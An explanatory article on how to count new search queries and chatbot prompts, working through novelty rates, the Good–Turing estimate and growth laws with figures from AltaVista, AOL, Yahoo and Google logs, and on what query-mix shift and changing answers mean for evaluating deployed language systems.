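# How many search queries are new, and what changing queries mean for evaluating deployed language systems

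## What counts as a new query, and what a shift in queries is

Google's search engine receives billions of queries a day, and 15% of them are ones the company has never seen before, according to its 2018 post *Improving Search for the next 20 years*. Developers test a search engine or a chatbot on queries they have already collected, but its users then send different ones, so a system that did well in testing may not be reliable on the queries it now receives.

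Google ran into the difficulty in May 2024, when it opened AI Overviews, machine-written answers that appear with the search results, to everyone in the United States. It had tested the feature on samples of typical queries and on a share of live traffic. Users then began posting strange answers. Google's *AI Overviews: About last week* traces one of them to the query "How many rocks should I eat?", which practically nobody had sent before. Almost no web pages addressed the question, apart from a piece of satire that a geological software company had republished, and the answer was based on it. The tests may well have been accurate about typical queries, but this one was not typical. How much that matters depends on how many such queries there are, and they are hard to count.

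### Ten submissions and a dozen novelty rates

A *query* is the text a user sends to a search engine, and a *prompt* is its counterpart for a chatbot. Each time a user sends one counts as a *submission*, so if five people send the same query once each, there are five submissions but one *distinct query*. A day's *novelty rate* is the share of its submissions whose query does not appear in the earlier record. To calculate it, an analyst must choose how far back that record goes (the *look-back window*) and when two strings count as the same query (*normalisation*, the rules for capitals, word order, spelling and spacing).

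Suppose that a small search engine receives these ten submissions on one day in the summer of 2025. The log is invented.

| Submission | Query | Same string last sent |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | youtube | the day before |
| 3 | weather paris | the day before |
| 4 | Weather Paris | never |
| 5 | weather paris tmrw | never |
| 6 | who is the pope | nine months before |
| 7 | how to prune roses | four months before |
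| 8, 9, 10 | kpop demon hunters | never before that day |

With exact matching and a one-year window, submissions 4, 5, 8, 9 and 10 are new, so the rate is 50%. A 30-day window adds the pope and roses queries, which raises it to 70%. If the analyst instead keeps the one-year window but ignores capitals and spells out abbreviations, and somebody sent "weather paris tomorrow" the day before, submissions 4 and 5 have matches and the rate drops to 30%. The remaining three submissions are one query sent by three people. If the record grows with every submission, only the first is new, and the rate is 10%.

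| How the analyst counts | One-year window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Exact strings, record closed at midnight | 50% | 70% |
| Exact strings, record grows during the day | 30% | 50% |
| Exact strings, each distinct query once | 43% (3 of 7) | 71% (5 of 7) |
| Normalised, record closed at midnight | 30% | 50% |
| Normalised, record grows during the day | 10% | 30% |
| Normalised, each distinct query once | 17% (1 of 6) | 50% (3 of 6) |

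The same queries give a rate anywhere from 10% to 71%, depending on how they are counted. Whether repeats count also matters for error rates. In its post on AI Overviews, Google reported a content-policy violation on fewer than one in seven million unique queries that showed an overview. Counting unique queries gives a bad answer the same weight whether one person or a million people saw it.

These choices also change the counts in real logs. *"Piaf" vs "Adele"* (2015) used fourteen months of queries from a Portuguese web portal, and normalisation alone cut the number of distinct strings by 23%, from 8,885,370 to 6,857,480. Rules also differ between studies. In *Analysis of a Very Large AltaVista Query Log*, a study of a leading 1990s search engine, Silverstein, Henzinger and colleagues (1998) counted two queries as the same if they had the same words with the same capitals, in any order.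 (They also distinguished queries from *requests*, so a user who asked for the second page of results made another request but not a new query.) Under their rule, "racing horse" and "horse racing" are the same query, but Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Generic Intent Representation in Web Search*, give the pair as an example of two different needs.

Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft took a million queries from one day on its search engine, Bing, and looked for each in a very large sample of the previous six months' queries. About 39% did not appear there. That is far above Google's 15%, but much of the gap may come from how the queries were counted. Zhang and colleagues had removed navigational queries, such as "youtube", which name the site a user wants and which people often repeat. They also looked back only six months, and they counted a query as new if it was in the log but not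 in their sample.

Most of these new queries belong to the *long tail*, the many queries that are each sent rarely but together make up much of the traffic. In the Bing sample, 55% of the queries had appeared 16 times or fewer, and 5% had appeared more than 32,768 times. An analyst with no earlier record can still estimate the chance that the next query is new by dividing the number of queries that occur exactly once by the total number of submissions (the Good–Turing estimate).

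### New words, new needs and new answers

In the invented log, "weather paris tmrw" is a new string for an old need. A system that can read the abbreviation needs nothing else new to answer it. "kpop demon hunters" expresses a new need, because it names a 2025 film that nobody could have searched for much earlier. Rogers (2025), in *Year in Search 2025*, counts the film among the moments that drove that year's searches. "who is the pope" is an old query whose right answer has changed. An American became pope in May 2025, so an answer naming Francis, which was right when the last user asked, was wrong by the summer.

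An exact-match novelty rate flags both the abbreviation and the film, and gives no way to tell them apart. It misses the pope, because the string is in the record. (The 30-day window in the example does flag it, but only because nobody had asked lately.)

People word the same need in many ways. For the test collection *UQV100*, Bailey, Moffat and colleagues wrote short stories that described 100 information needs and asked 263 crowd workers what they would type. The workers produced 10,835 queries, and 5,764 distinct ones remained after normalisation and spelling correction, or about 58 wordings for each need. Silverstein and colleagues had already allowed for this when they wrote that the many rare queries in their own log meant that users' needs were diverse, "or at least are specified in diverse ways".

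To separate new words from new needs, an analyst has to match queries by meaning. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to turn each query into a list of numbers, so that queries whose users clicked on the same page lie close together. They then looked for each query's nearest neighbours among 700 million earlier ones. With a loose limit on distance, the share of queries without a match fell by half, from 38% to 19%. But human judges checked the neighbours of 100 queries and found that in the tail only 47% expressed the same need. Correcting for false matches reduces the fall to about 35%, which would leave roughly a quarter of the queries new. A strict limit raised the share of true matches in the tail to 80%, but then only 16% of tail queries had any neighbour. So a good part of the tail consists of old needs in new words, but the exact share is unknown, and the judges saw only 50 tail queries.

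The matching rule can affect the novelty rate even more for chatbot prompts. *SemanticALLI* (2026), a paper on storing and reusing the work of a data-analysis agent, ran 500 test prompts. None matched an earlier prompt exactly, but 194 matched one by meaning, so the novelty rate is 100% or 61%, depending on the rule. The prompts came from a purpose-built challenge set, and live traffic may behave differently. *TweakLLM* (Cheema, Aamir and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations, storing the first half of two public collections of chatbot logs and looking up the prompts from the second half. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 68% of those prompts had a stored neighbour with a similarity above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 40% in WildChat. But similar prompts may still need different answers. The paper's example is "Why is X good?" and "Why is X bad?", which share nearly all their words.

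None of these matching methods detects when the right answer to a query changes but the query itself stays the same. Kulkarni, Teevan and colleagues give the example of the query "earthquake" in *Understanding Temporal Query Dynamics* (2011). The *New York Times* is a relevant result only after a major earthquake, while the Wikipedia page on earthquakes is always relevant.

The same thing happens to test sets. SelfAware, a question set from 2023, gives "China" as the correct answer to "What is the most populated country in the world?", but by 2025 the correct answer was India. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, picked out the questions in five such sets whose answers can change over time and had a program look up the current answers. In July 2025, between 24% and 64% of each set's stored answers to those questions disagreed with what the program found. Annotators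 judged the look-up right in about 90% of the cases they checked, so some of the disagreement comes from look-up errors. The lowest and highest figures both belong to sets released in 2019, so age alone does not explain the spread. Models can therefore be marked wrong for giving current answers, as GPT-4o-mini was on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the set.

### Query-mix shift and answer change

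Here *x* is a query and *y* is its right answer. The mix of queries is P(*x*), the probability that a user sends each query. The link from a query to its answer is P(*y*|*x*), the probability that *y* is the right answer to *x*.

*Query-mix shift* is a change in P(*x*) while P(*y*|*x*) stays the same. Users ask different things, but the answer to any given query does not change. This is usually called covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. *Answer change* is a change in P(*y*|*x*), meaning that the same query now has a different answer.

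Many writers call answer change "concept drift", but papers define the term differently. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) reserves it for a change in P(*y*|*x*) with P(*x*) fixed, whereas *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, applies it to any change in the joint distribution P(*x*, *y*), which includes a pure change of mix. "Covariate drift" can also be misread. In *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015), it covers every change in P(*x*), whether or not the answers change, and "pure covariate drift" is the case where they don't.

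The mix of queries can shift without any new queries. If weather questions grow from a tenth of the traffic to half, and every string is already in the record, the mix changes greatly while the novelty rate is zero. A large shift may be happening in search now. Mohan (2026), in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.*, reports that queries to AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, have more than doubled every quarter since its launch a year earlier. Unless all other searches grew as fast, the typical query has changed, regardless of the novelty rate.

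### From a novelty rate to an accuracy

Let *u* be the novelty rate. Every submission is either seen or new, so

overall accuracy = (1 − *u*) × accuracy on seen queries + *u* × accuracy on new queries.

If *u* = 0.15 and a system answers 95% of seen queries correctly, those queries contribute 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.8075 to its overall accuracy. Overall accuracy could then be anywhere from 80.75%, if the system gets every new query wrong, to 95.75%, if it gets every new query right. Testing on seen queries alone cannot narrow that range. To promise 90% overall accuracy, the developer would have to show that the system answers at least 62% of new queries correctly.

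A novelty rate limits how much of a system's performance is unknown, but it does not measure how often the system fails. A smaller *u* does not make the system better, either. When an analyst loosens the matching rule, some queries move from the new group to the seen group, and any errors on them now count in the seen group, so the analyst can't rely on the 95% without measuring it again.

How much accuracy drops on new queries differs greatly between systems, even when they face the same share of new queries. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, split the questions of several test sets by whether the training data contained them. In Natural Questions, a set of questions from a search engine, no test question was an exact copy of a training question, but annotators found a paraphrase in the training data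 for 32.5% of the test questions they checked. The best system of the time, which looked up Wikipedia pages before it answered, scored 51.4% overall. It scored 71.3% on repeated questions, 48.3% on new questions whose answer appeared in the training data, and 34.5% when the answer was new as well. A second system, which answered without looking anything up, scored 67.6% on repeated questions but only 0.8% when both the question and the answer were new. Models have improved enormously since 2020, so these scores don't describe current systems.

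Accuracy on seen queries can also change. Suppose the 95% is an average over two equal groups, easy queries at 99% and hard ones at 91%. If hard queries grow to three quarters of the seen traffic, the average falls to 93%. This is query-mix shift, and the developer can calculate the new figure by weighting each group's old test score by its current share of seen traffic (reweighting). Now suppose the mix stays the same, but the right answer changes for two in every hundred seen submissions, all of which the system used to get right, and it keeps giving the old answers. Accuracy on seen queries again falls to 93%, but reweighting can't detect the drop because the outdated answers still count as correct under the old answer key. Somebody has to look the answers up again. In both examples, the range for overall accuracy falls to between 79.05% and 94.05%, while the novelty rate stays at 15%.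 *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Temporal Dimensions in Natural Language Queries* argues generally that a single accuracy score mixes such effects together, and proposes tracking changing answers and changing popularity separately.

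## Counting new queries in the AltaVista log of 1998

*The Archive Query Log* (Reimer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) compares 45 query logs, and AltaVista's log from the summer of 1998 is one of the two largest private ones. Outsiders cannot recount its queries, but Silverstein and colleagues published enough totals to work out how many were new.

### What the log contains

The log records 993,208,159 requests to AltaVista's main site in the United States over 43 days, from 2 August to 13 September 1998. About 15% of the requests were empty. *Analysis of a Very Large Web Search Engine Query Log*, a later version of the study by Silverstein, Marais and colleagues, attributes two thirds of these to people who did not understand the advanced search form. Another 268 million requests were for a further page of results. That leaves 575,244,993 submissions, containing 153,645,050 distinct queries.

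The matching rule ignored word order and operators (symbols such as the plus sign, which made a word compulsory). It kept capitals, so "sex" and "SEX" both appear among the 25 most frequent queries, with 1,551,477 and 150,699 submissions. Keeping capitals raises the number of distinct queries, while ignoring word order lowers it. The net effect is unknown because nobody has published a recount under other rules.

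Some of the traffic came from programs. The second most frequent query, "applet", was submitted 1,169,031 times, nearly always by a robot. Silverstein and colleagues also attribute the longest session in the log, with 172,325 queries, to robots or other automatic agents. A robot that repeats one query lowers the novelty rate because it adds many submissions but only one distinct query, while one that works through a list of names raises the rate. Removing "applet" would change the share of first occurrences by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the total amount of robot traffic is unknown.

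### Three percentages from the same counts

In this log 63.7% of the distinct queries occurred once, or about 97.9 million queries. Together with the two totals, that gives three percentages:

| Quantity | Calculation (millions) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct queries that occurred once | 97.9 / 153.6 | 63.7% |
| Submissions that were the first occurrence of their query | 153.6 / 575.2 | 26.7% |
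| Good–Turing estimate for the next submission | 97.9 / 575.2 | 17.0% |

It is easy to mistake 63.7% for a statement about searches. Silverstein and colleagues themselves write that "almost two-thirds of all queries are asked only once" in six weeks. By "queries" they mean distinct queries, but a reader who takes the word to mean searches will conclude that most searches are unique, which is false. The published frequencies show how far a count of distinct queries differs from a count of submissions:

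| Times the query occurred | Share of distinct queries | Share of submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 63.7% | 17.0% |
| Twice | 16.2% | 8.7% |
| Three times | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| More than three times | 13.6% | 69.1% |

The last column is calculated from the totals. More than two thirds of the submissions were for queries that occurred at least four times. The invented ten-submission log in the previous section has the same gap. Under exact matching, five of its seven distinct queries (71%) occur once, but they account for only half of the submissions.

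The 26.7% is a share of submissions, but it is an average over the whole log, and most early submissions counted as new because the record started empty. Suppose that an analyst shuffles the log and cuts it in half. A query that occurred once has a 1/2 chance of appearing in the first half, one that occurred twice has a 3/4 chance, and one that occurred three times has a 7/8 chance. Adding these chances over all the distinct queries gives about 97 million distinct queries in the first half, and the second half would add about 57 million more. First occurrences would therefore make up around 34% of submissions in the first half and around 20% in the second. By the end of the log, the rate would be down to about 17%, which is the Good–Turing estimate. That is the relevant figure for a developer who wants to know how many of tomorrow's queries will be new.

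### Errors in the counts

Silverstein and colleagues report an average of 3.97 submissions per distinct query, but their totals give 3.74. If 3.97 is right, first occurrences make up 25.2% of submissions and the Good–Turing estimate is 16.0%. They counted duplicates separately from their other analyses, so that count may have covered more submissions, about 610 million rather than 575 million. They also report that the 25 most frequent queries, which add up to 9.0 million submissions, make up 1.5% of the total. That is correct for 610 million, but for 575 million the share would round to 1.6%. This explanation is only a guess, and the discrepancy is small.

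The other error comes from how they stored the queries. Their machine had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for more than a hundred million strings, so they kept a *fingerprint* of each query, a 32-bit number computed from its text. Two different queries with the same fingerprint count as one. There must have been millions of these collisions, although Silverstein and colleagues thought any collision unlikely, while allowing for a slight undercount. A 32-bit number has about 4.29 billion possible values, and by the end of the log 154 million of them were taken, so each new query had a 3.6% chance of sharing a fingerprint with an earlier one. If the fingerprints were evenly spread, the log contained about 156.5 million distinct queries, 2.8 million more than the study reports. Correcting for this raises the share of first occurrences to 27.2% and the Good–Turing estimate to 17.6%.

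### Why queries that occur once predict new ones

The estimate, named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, uses the queries already in the log to estimate the chance of meeting one that is not. Suppose we take one submission out of the log and look for its query in what remains. The query will be missing only if it occurred once, in which case the submission would have been new to the rest of the log. If we do this for each submission in turn, the share that are new equals the number of singletons divided by the number of submissions. In the ten-submission log, it is five out of ten.

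The next submission to arrive is like the one taken out, because an analyst compares each with a log that does not contain it. If all submissions come from the same source, the next one should have about the same chance of being new as the one taken out.

The algebra gives the same result. Let *p* be the probability that a submission is for a particular query, and let *N* be the number of submissions so far. The probability that the next submission is for that query and none of the earlier *N* were is *p*(1 − *p*)^*N*. The probability that the query is a singleton, meaning exactly one of the *N* submissions was for it, is *Np*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1). Summed over all possible queries, the first expression gives the chance that the next query is new, and the second gives the expected number of singletons. Dividing the second sum by *N* leaves the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1), which differs from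 the first only by a factor of (1 − *p*) in each term. That factor is practically 1 for any query rare enough to be missing from a large log.

With half a billion submissions, random error is negligible. The argument can still fail because it assumes that each submission is an independent draw and that the source stays the same.

Users' queries are not independent draws, and repeats by the same person push the estimate below the true rate. Someone who sends a rare query, reads the results and sends it again turns a singleton into a query that occurs twice, even though nobody else has ever sent it. If every user sent every query twice, the log would have no singletons and the estimate would be zero, even though new queries kept arriving.

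Users often repeat their own queries. Xie and O'Hallaron (2002), in *Locality in Search Engine Queries and Its Implications for Caching*, studied logs from two search engines and attributed 16% to 22% of the queries to users repeating their own earlier queries. How much this matters for AltaVista depends on how many of the rare queries were such repeats, which the published counts do not show. As a rough gauge, if every query that occurred exactly twice had been sent both times by the same person, the chance of a new query would have been 21.3% rather than 17.0%.

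*A Refreshing Perspective of Search Engine Caching* (Cambazoglu, Junqueira and colleagues, 2010) reports that 32.1% of repeats in a Yahoo log came within a minute of the previous submission of the same query. This figure includes both impatient users resubmitting a query and different users submitting the same popular query. The most frequent query occurred 372,447 times in nine days, or about once every two seconds, so it would repeat within a minute even if every user acted independently. I see no way to separate the two kinds of repeat using the published numbers.

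The assumption of a stable source also fails, though perhaps not badly over six weeks. Silvestri (2008), in *Design trade offs for search engine caching*, observed that the distribution of queries changes slowly over time. This change also makes the true rate higher than the estimate, because a submission taken from the middle of the log can match an earlier or later one, while the next submission after the log ends can only match an earlier one. For example, if a film comes out the day after the log ends, the first search for it will be a new query, and the log contains no sign of it. Together, these errors make the 17% estimate more likely to be too low than too high.

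### How the rate falls as the log grows

The longer the record, the fewer submissions are new. A common way to describe this is a growth law, known in linguistics as Heaps' law:

*V* = *K* · *N*^*β*

Here *V* is the number of distinct queries in *N* submissions, *K* is a constant that sets the scale, and *β* is an exponent between 0 and 1. If *β* were 1, the number of distinct queries would grow in proportion to the number of submissions. The smaller *β* is, the faster the share of new queries falls as submissions accumulate.

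The slope of the curve is the average number of distinct queries that one more submission adds, which is the chance that the submission is new. Differentiating gives a slope of *β* · *V*/*N*. The Good–Turing estimate of the same chance is the number of singletons divided by *N*. Setting the two equal shows that the exponent *β* is the number of singletons divided by *V*, which is the share of distinct queries that occur once. For AltaVista this share is 0.637, and multiplying it by *V*/*N*, which is 26.7%, gives back the 17.0%. The 63.7% therefore measures how fast the rate of new queries falls as the log grows.

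Under this law the rate of new queries is proportional to *N*^(*β* − 1), or *N*^(−0.363) for AltaVista. The rate would fall from 17.0% to 13.2% in a log twice as long, and to about 7% in a log ten times as long, which at the same traffic means 430 days. A percentage such as Google's 15% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long a record it is based on.

The 7% is somewhat doubtful because the law does not fit the whole of AltaVista's own log. For any log shorter than about 15 million submissions, roughly one day of AltaVista's traffic, it gives more distinct queries than submissions, which is impossible. It is also slightly off at half the log, where it gives a rate of 21.9%. The rate for a shuffled half-log can be calculated directly. A query that occurred once or twice in the full log has a 1/2 chance of leaving exactly one copy in the half, and one that occurred three times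 has a 3/8 chance. These queries give 65.1 million singletons among 287.6 million submissions. More frequent queries add at most another 5.2 million, so the rate is between 22.6% and 24.5%.

This is because *β* is not constant. After one submission, every query in the log is a singleton and the exponent is 1. Halfway through the shuffled log it is between 0.67 and 0.73, and at the end it is 0.637. If it keeps falling and people keep searching for the same things, a log ten times as long would have a rate below 7%. But over 430 days, new events and products would change what people search for and push the rate back up. Silverstein's totals are not enough to determine which effect would be larger.

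### AOL's rows and AOL's queries

In 2006 AOL released three months of searches by about 650,000 of its users, then withdrew the data. The accompanying description, *500k User Session Collection*, lists 36,389,567 lines of data and 10,154,742 distinct queries. The number of distinct queries is 28% of the number of lines, which is close to AltaVista's 26.7% only by coincidence.

One submission can produce several lines in this file. If a user clicked on two results, the query has two lines, and a request for the next page of results appears as the same query with a later time. AOL counts 21,011,340 submissions, which it calls new queries, and 7,887,022 requests for a next page. The remaining 7.5 million lines are second and further clicks. First occurrences make up 48% of the 21.0 million submissions.

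The mistake is easy to make and has spread. Reimer and colleagues list the 36.4 million lines as queries in their comparison, and so does *Popular Queries*, a blog post about caching. Gan and Suel (2009), in *Improved Techniques for Result Caching in Web Search Engines*, also begin with "36,389,567 queries", but then remove requests for further pages and queries made up entirely of very common words. This leaves 17,448,985 submissions containing 10,087,344 distinct queries, a ratio of 58%. The share of distinct queries in the same file can therefore be 28%, 48% or 58%, depending on what counts as a submission.

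A Good–Turing estimate for AOL would be more useful, but the available counts from Gan and Suel do not allow it, because at least one count must be wrong. They report 5,605,830 queries that occurred once and 1,005,241 that occurred twice. The other 3.5 million distinct queries must each have occurred at least three times, which requires at least 10.4 million submissions, but only 9.8 million remain.

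### What sampling does to novelty

Even the 48% is too high for AOL's traffic as a whole, because the file is a sample of users. Arrington (2006), in *AOL*, quotes a company spokesman who said the sample covered about 1.5% of the people who searched in May and a third of one percent of all searches in the period. If three people send "kpop demon hunters" and the sample includes only one of them, the two repeats in the full log are missing from the sample, and the query looks rare.

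The shuffled half of the AltaVista log is also a random sample of half the submissions. Sampling alone raises the share of first occurrences from 26.7% to about 34%, and the Good–Turing estimate from 17.0% to at least 22.6%. AOL's sample is far smaller than a half, but it includes every submission from each chosen user, so it keeps people's repeats of their own queries and loses only matches with users outside it. The rate for the full traffic must have been lower than 48%, but we can't tell from the file how much lower.

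Sampling by query avoids the problem. Yahoo assigned each query to a server by a number computed from its text, so every copy of a query went to the same server. Cambazoglu and colleagues took their log from some of those servers, so it contains either all the submissions of a query or none, and its proportions should be close to those of the full traffic. The log has 130,320,176 submissions over nine days, with 65,100,647 distinct queries and 49,679,763 singletons. First occurrences make up 50% of the submissions, and the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next query is new is 38%.

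That is more than twice AltaVista's 17%, and the size of the log does not explain the difference. Cambazoglu and colleagues describe a search engine that serves thousands of queries per second, so Yahoo's full traffic over the nine days was probably well over a billion submissions, more than AltaVista had in 43 days. A growth law fitted to one search engine evidently does not apply to another. Yahoo's users may have searched for more varied things, and the web had grown enormously by then. The shorter period could also have mattered, because people had less time to repeat a query.

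Other logs vary even more. In the table the last three rows use the totals that Reimer and colleagues collected.

| Log | Period | Submissions (millions) | Distinct queries (millions) | First occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AltaVista, 1998 | 43 days | 575.2 | 153.6 | 26.7% |
| AOL, 2006 (sample of users) | 3 months | 21.0 | 10.2 | 48.3% |
| Yahoo (sample by query) | 9 days | 130.3 | 65.1 | 50.0% |
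| Lycos, 2000 | 1 day | 0.5 | 0.24 | 48.7% |
| Sogou, 2009 | 1 month | 18.4 | 4.6 | 24.9% |
| Baidu, 2012 | not given | 363.0 | 10.4 | 2.9% |

Baidu's 2.9% is so low that rare queries may have been removed from the log before the count, though the comparison gives no details. Sogou and Baidu are Chinese search engines, and differences in language and matching rules may also affect the figures. The table is therefore not a reliable history of how novelty changed between 1998 and 2012.

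### Caches measure the same thing

A search engine can use a *result cache* to store the results of earlier queries and return them when a query is repeated, without searching its index again. A query whose results are in the cache is a *hit*, and any other query is a *miss*. The first occurrence of a query is always a miss, however large the cache is. With unlimited space and no expiry, every later occurrence is a hit. The highest possible hit rate is therefore 1 − *V*/*N*, where *V* is the number of distinct queries and *N* is the total number of queries. Subtracting a published maximum hit rate for an unlimited cache from 100% gives the novelty rate.

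Markatos (2000), in *On Caching Search Engine Query Results*, applied this relation to a log of 927,010 submissions to the search engine Excite from a single day in 1997. The average query occurred 1.33 times, so the ceiling was 25% and 75% of the submissions were first occurrences. For AltaVista, he used the reported average of 3.97 and got a ceiling of 75%, although the totals give 73%. The two logs differ in length and in what counts as a query, because Markatos counted each page of results as a separate query and Silverstein and colleagues did not.

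He suspected that the ceiling on Excite's hit rate was low mostly because the log was short, and tested this by measuring the hit rate for each successive block of 50,000 submissions. The rate started low, reached 25% about halfway through and levelled off at around 29%. His cache was large but not unlimited, so some of the misses may be repeats whose results it had already dropped. Still, the rise reflects the growth law, since a smaller share of queries miss as the record gets longer.

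The Yahoo log allows a rough check of the Good–Turing estimate. If 38% of submissions are new by the end of the nine days, an unlimited cache should by then have a hit rate of about 62%. In a simulation by Cambazoglu and colleagues, such a cache reached rates of up to 60%. That is the best hourly rate, not the average for the last day, so the typical rate at the end was probably somewhat lower than the estimate implies. One would expect a lower rate if users repeat themselves and their interests change.

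They also understate the misses by writing that only singletons miss when the cache is large enough. All 65.1 million first occurrences in their log miss, including 15.4 million whose queries come back later. Over the nine days, starting with an empty cache, the hit rate can average at most 50%, whereas counting only singletons as misses would give 62%. AltaVista's 63.7% involves the same mistake of using the number of queries that occur once in place of the number that occur for the first time.

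Working caches do not keep results forever, because the web changes and stored results go out of date. Yahoo gave each entry a time limit, after which the next submission of the query counted as a miss. Simulations with different limits, without any refreshing of old entries, gave these averages over the nine days:

| Time limit | Hits | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 33.7% | 66.3% |
| 16 hours | 37.2% | 62.8% |
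| 24 hours | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| None (from the totals) | 50.0% | 50.0% |

With a time limit of eight hours, a query misses if the engine has not computed its results in the last eight hours, so the miss rate is close to the novelty rate for an eight-hour look-back window. It is slightly higher than the novelty rate because an entry can expire even if someone submitted the query an hour earlier. Raising the limit from eight hours to nine days lowers the miss rate by only 16 percentage points. Half of all submissions in the log have no earlier match, so they miss under any time limit.

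For the same reason, the miss rate of a live system's cache is at best an upper limit on the share of queries that are new. On Yahoo's servers the average hit rate was 41.0%, or 49.2% when the engine used its idle time to recompute expired entries, which did not change what users asked. *Popular Queries* adds that a cache may also have to match the user's language, safe-search setting and other options, so even a query that somebody sent a minute ago can miss.

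A hit can still give a poor answer, because the results may be out of date. In the simulation without a time limit, the results users received were on average 5.6 days old by the end of the nine days, which Cambazoglu and colleagues considered unacceptable for a search engine.

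## Google's statement that 15% of searches are new

The published totals for AltaVista and Yahoo are enough to calculate a novelty rate and check it, but Google has published a rate without the totals. Google has also changed its wording over the years, and its early statements contain more detail about the method than its later ones.

### From 20–25% down to 15%

In June 2007 Udi Manber, a vice president of engineering at Google, told a technology conference that Google had never before seen 20 to 25% of the queries it received that day. Search Engine Roundtable's *A Quarter of Google Searches Are Never Seen Before* (2007) relayed the claim, which drew enough attention that Google soon qualified it. Schwartz's *That 25% New Queries Figure?* quotes Google's reply that it did not keep searches from 1998 and could not compute the exact number, so it had given a "ballpark number" based on assumptions.

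Matt Cutts, a Google engineer, added that the estimate was about right when looking back "a month or so". He wrote that it also depended on whether one counted only web searches or also searches of blogs, books and patents. Limiting the comparison to about a month makes the claim weaker than Manber's, because Google may have received the same query six weeks earlier.

Google's *Reach more customers with broad match* (2008), a post for advertisers, gave the most explicit time window. It reported that 20% of each day's queries were ones the company had not seen "in at least 90 days, if at all". Google's *This week in search 1/8/10* (January 2010) reported that more than a third of queries were "never seen before" when duplicates were excluded, and more than a fifth when they were included. Most of the 2010 post's statistics described weekday traffic in the United States.

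The 2008 and 2010 figures are hard to reconcile. A query Google has never seen is also one it has not seen in the last 90 days, so the "never" rate cannot be higher than the 90-day rate for the same traffic. Yet the 90-day rate was 20% in 2008, and the "never" rate was more than 20% fourteen months later. The share of new queries may have risen in between, or American weekday searches may be more varied than other searches. Or "never" in 2010 may have meant something like "not in the last few months", as it had in Cutts's comment.

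The 2010 pair also shows how often users sent the new queries. Let *S* be the number of submissions and *D* the number of distinct queries in the same period. New queries made up about a third of *D* and a fifth of *S*, so users sent each one, on average,

(*S*/5) ÷ (*D*/3) = 0.6 × *S*/*D* times.

*S*/*D* is the average number of searches per distinct query, so users sent new queries about 0.6 times as often as the average distinct query. The same calculation gives 1.2 × *S*/*D* for queries Google had seen before, twice the figure for new ones. The 0.6 is approximate because Google wrote "more than" for both shares. If new queries were less than two fifths of distinct queries and less than a quarter of searches, the ratio would be between 0.5 and 0.75.

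If a tester builds a test set by drawing distinct queries at random from a query log, a third of the test set will be new queries, although new queries make up only a fifth of what users send.

The 15% figure first appeared in 2013. The Journal's *500 million searches a day are for things Google has never heard* quotes John Wiley, the lead designer of Google Search, who told Bloomberg TV that 15% of each day's queries were "questions we've never seen before". At 100 billion searches a month, that was about 495 million new queries a day.

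### The same figure ever since

Google repeated the number in 2017 when it announced Project Owl, a campaign against unreliable search results. Search Engine Land's *Google reaffirms 15% of searches are new, never been searched before* quotes Google as saying that "15 percent of searches we see every day are new". John Mueller and Mariya Moeva of Google gave the figure at the company's developer conference in May 2018. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2018) quotes one of them as saying that about 15% of each day's queries were "completely new ones", which the speaker found surprising "every time I look at it".

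A year later the figure appeared in Google's *Reach more of the right customers with phrase match and broad match* (2019), with a footnote that dates it ("Google internal data, May 2019") but gives no method. In August 2020 somebody asked on Twitter for a recent confirmation, and Danny Sullivan of Google replied, "That stat is still correct." Schwartz (2020) suggested to him that searches about the pandemic might have raised the figure, but reports no new number in reply. In February 2022 Google tweeted that 15% of all Google searches "have never been searched before", and Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022) noted that the claim was not new.

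Read literally, that tweet makes a different claim from the others. "All Google searches" could mean every search in the record, and the share of first occurrences is higher across a whole record than on its last day. In AltaVista's log, the share was 26.7% overall and 17.0% on the last day. Google probably meant the daily rate, but nobody outside the company can tell from the wording.

Google's Brendon Kraham said the share had been 15% "for more than a decade" in *How well do you know Google Search?*, an interview on the company's marketing site, Think with Google. At Search Central Live, a Google event in New York, Mueller said he had expected AI systems to raise the number a little, but that whenever Google recalculated it, the result was "always around 15%". His exact words may differ, because the quotation comes from the reporter's notes in Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15%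 Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search*. His remark is still the clearest evidence that Google recalculates the figure rather than just repeating it.

Google's page about how Search works still included the sentence in August 2026. That May, the Russian broadcaster Пятый канал gave the figure as 15% of daily search *phrases* in *Секреты поисковых запросов*, its report on a *Daily Mail* article about a book by Google's data editor. If "phrases" meant distinct queries, and the 2010 ratio of 0.6 still held, new queries would make up only 9% of submissions. Google's wording refers to searches, so 15% is comparable to the 2010 figure of one fifth, rather than one third.

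### What Google leaves out

In its statements since 2013, Google has not given a look-back window or explained when two strings count as the same query. Normalisation alone removed 23% of the distinct strings in the Portuguese log described earlier, so the matching rule could change the rate by several percentage points. Google also has not said which countries and languages the 15% covers, whether it filters out automated queries, or how much the rate varies from day to day. "Around 15%" could mean a range as narrow as 14.5% to 15.5% or as wide as 12% to 18%.

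Images make new queries harder to count now than in 2013. Two people who photograph the same backpack produce different files, so a rule that matches only identical queries would count each photo as new. Think with Google reports more than 20 billion visual searches a month with Google Lens, or 240 billion a year, which is nearly 5% of Google's 5 trillion yearly searches. If Google counts every photo as new, photos make up almost a third of the 15%. If it leaves them out, the 15% describes only typed and spoken searches. Mohan reports that more than one in six searches in the United States now use voice or images, but her post is about AI Mode, so she may mean only searches there. Speech is easier to match because the system turns it into text, although two transcriptions of the same words can differ.

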